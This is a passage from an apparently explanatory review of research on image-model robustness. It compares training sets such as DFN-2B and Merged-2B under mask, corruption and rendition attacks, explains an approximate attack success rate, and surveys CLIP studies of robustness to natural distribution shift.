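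DFN-2B is drawn from a large web pool called CommonPool (*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, 2025). A separate network selects which image-caption pairs to keep (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023). The model trained on DFN-2B resists faint circles better than either MetaCLIP model, but it is the weakest of the four against strong ones. At 31% opacity it is level with the full MetaCLIP model (35.5% against 35.3%), so the ranking of these two training sets depends on the strength of the mask, much as rankings under a norm can depend on the budget. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, but they did not check the dataset for this.

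The Merged-2B model does best in every column except clean accuracy, and the paper credits its mixture of sources, but its training also differed. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *EVA-CLIP*, built the set from two web collections, taking 1.6 billion image-text pairs from LAION-2B and 0.4 billion from COYO-700M. They started the image half of the model from a pretrained network, EVA-02, and the text half from OpenAI's CLIP, and they hid half of each image's patches during training. In their tests on a smaller model and another dataset, starting from pretrained networks raised clean accuracy from 67.1% to 68.9% with fewer than half as many training samples. They did not test how this affects resistance to masks, so it is unknown how much of the 5.5-point lead over DFN-2B comes from the images.

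### How the success rate is approximated

Computing the success rate requires the clean original of every altered image. For corruptions and renditions, Zimmerli and colleagues used a substitute clean set instead:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{approx}}=\frac{\text{accuracy on substitute set}-\text{accuracy on altered images}}{\text{accuracy on substitute set}}$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 clean images right. After the change, it fails on 200 of those but gets 20 of the other 200 right. The true success rate is 200/800, or 25%. The approximation uses only the drop in correct images, from 800 to 620, and gives 180/800, or 22.5%. Across 36 models and 19 changes for which the originals existed, it understated the true rate by 3.09 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93.

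The researchers conclude that the approximation still ranks models consistently. Their check gives weaker support for ImageNet-R, because its paintings and sketches have no clean originals. The substitute is a set of ordinary photographs of the same 200 categories, so the score also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images.

ImageNet-R, one of the six tests, supplies about 60% of the main result's 3.2-point slope. Least squares on the paper's figures gives a drop of 11.3 points per tenfold increase in data for ImageNet-R's renditions alone, and 1.5 points for the average of the other five tests. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet-R slope is so steep because web-scale collections may already contain paintings and sketches. If so, the slope partly measures how closely the training images resemble the test images.

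Including renditions can also reverse a ranking. ConvNeXt-L, trained on 14 million images, has an average success rate of 18.3% over the five other changes, against 21.0% for the Merged-2B model. With renditions included, the averages are 20.7% and 18.5%.

The approximation has the same formula as DD-RobustBench's drop rate, so it can also favour a less accurate model. On renditions, the full MetaCLIP model has a lower success rate than the DFN-2B model (8.3% against 9.0%), but it classifies slightly fewer renditions correctly (about 86.6% against 86.9%).

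### Fixed changes and worst cases

None of the six changes is tailored to the model under test. Every photograph gets the same circles, and the colour changes are random. An attacker who can try several random changes on each image will do better. If each random hue shift has an independent 10% chance of fooling a model on a given image, an attacker who can try 20 shifts will succeed on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, of images.

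Averaging also hides the worst case, as it did for C²R. The Merged-2B model's average is 18.5%, but the strongest circles fool it on 69.8% of the images it originally classified correctly. For all 36 models, the most damaging change was a mask. Since an attacker could also pick a different mask for each image, even the highest rate in the paper is a lower bound on what masks can achieve.

Zimmerli and colleagues drop the norm budget so that a test can cover attacks that visibly alter a picture. Someone trying to get a harmful picture past an automatic filter, for example, needs people to recognise it but doesn't need to hide the alteration. The circle masks come from earlier work on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In *Seeing Through the Mask*, Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024) wanted pictures that defeat any model, and argued that invisible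 perturbations usually work only on the model they were made for. Their limit was that people must still be able to tell what the picture shows.

That limit needs testing with people. In the 2025 study, six participants sorted pictures covered by one of the strongest polygon masks into ten categories. Their average accuracy fell from 100% without the mask to 93.3% at 50% opacity, while DINOv2-B fell to 86.5% and an ordinary ResNet50 to 26.2%. Each person saw only 25 pictures at each opacity level, and none saw the circle masks, so it is less certain that the strongest circles leave every object recognisable.

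A norm-bounded attack such as AutoAttack tests whether any perturbation in a small, defined set fools the model. Fixed masks and corruptions measure how often the model fails on pictures altered in a known way, such as by damage, an unusual style or one filter applied to every picture. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Under PGD at 1/255, Singh and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 and a DINOv2 model kept nearly the same share of their correct answers, 21% and 22%. Here the average success rate is 47.5% for ResNet50 and 22% for DINOv2-B. Zimmerli and colleagues call for gradient-based attacks to test whether their trends hold. Until someone runs them, we can infer little about worst-case robustness from the 3.2 points.

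### Training sources and natural shifts

Studies of CLIP have compared training sources more carefully, though only on unaltered pictures of unusual kinds, such as sketches or objects seen from odd angles. They often measure effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the unusual pictures exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary ones predicts. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same ResNet-50 image network on six sources, in most cases with no more than 15 million images. Models trained on images from the stock-photo site Shutterstock did best on sketches, and those trained on images from Reddit did best on objects in unfamiliar positions. Mixing two sources gave robustness between that of the two, even when the mixture was twice as large as either.

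Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, examined 83 published CLIP models and 127 ImageNet classifiers. CLIP models trained on LAION handled unusual shapes better, while those trained on OpenAI's private collection handled unusual backgrounds and poses better. Models trained on LAION subsets of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images all followed the same trend line between overall accuracy and robustness, so extra images from the same source did not improve robustness beyond what accuracy predicted.

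Even effective robustness can mislead when training sets differ. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on Flickr photographs seemed more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet accuracy was the baseline, but mostly less robust when the baseline was accuracy on Flickr photographs. The paper proposes using accuracy on both test sets together to predict accuracy under distribution shift. On a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, this cut the apparent advantage of ImageNet-trained models from 3.9 points to 0.6.
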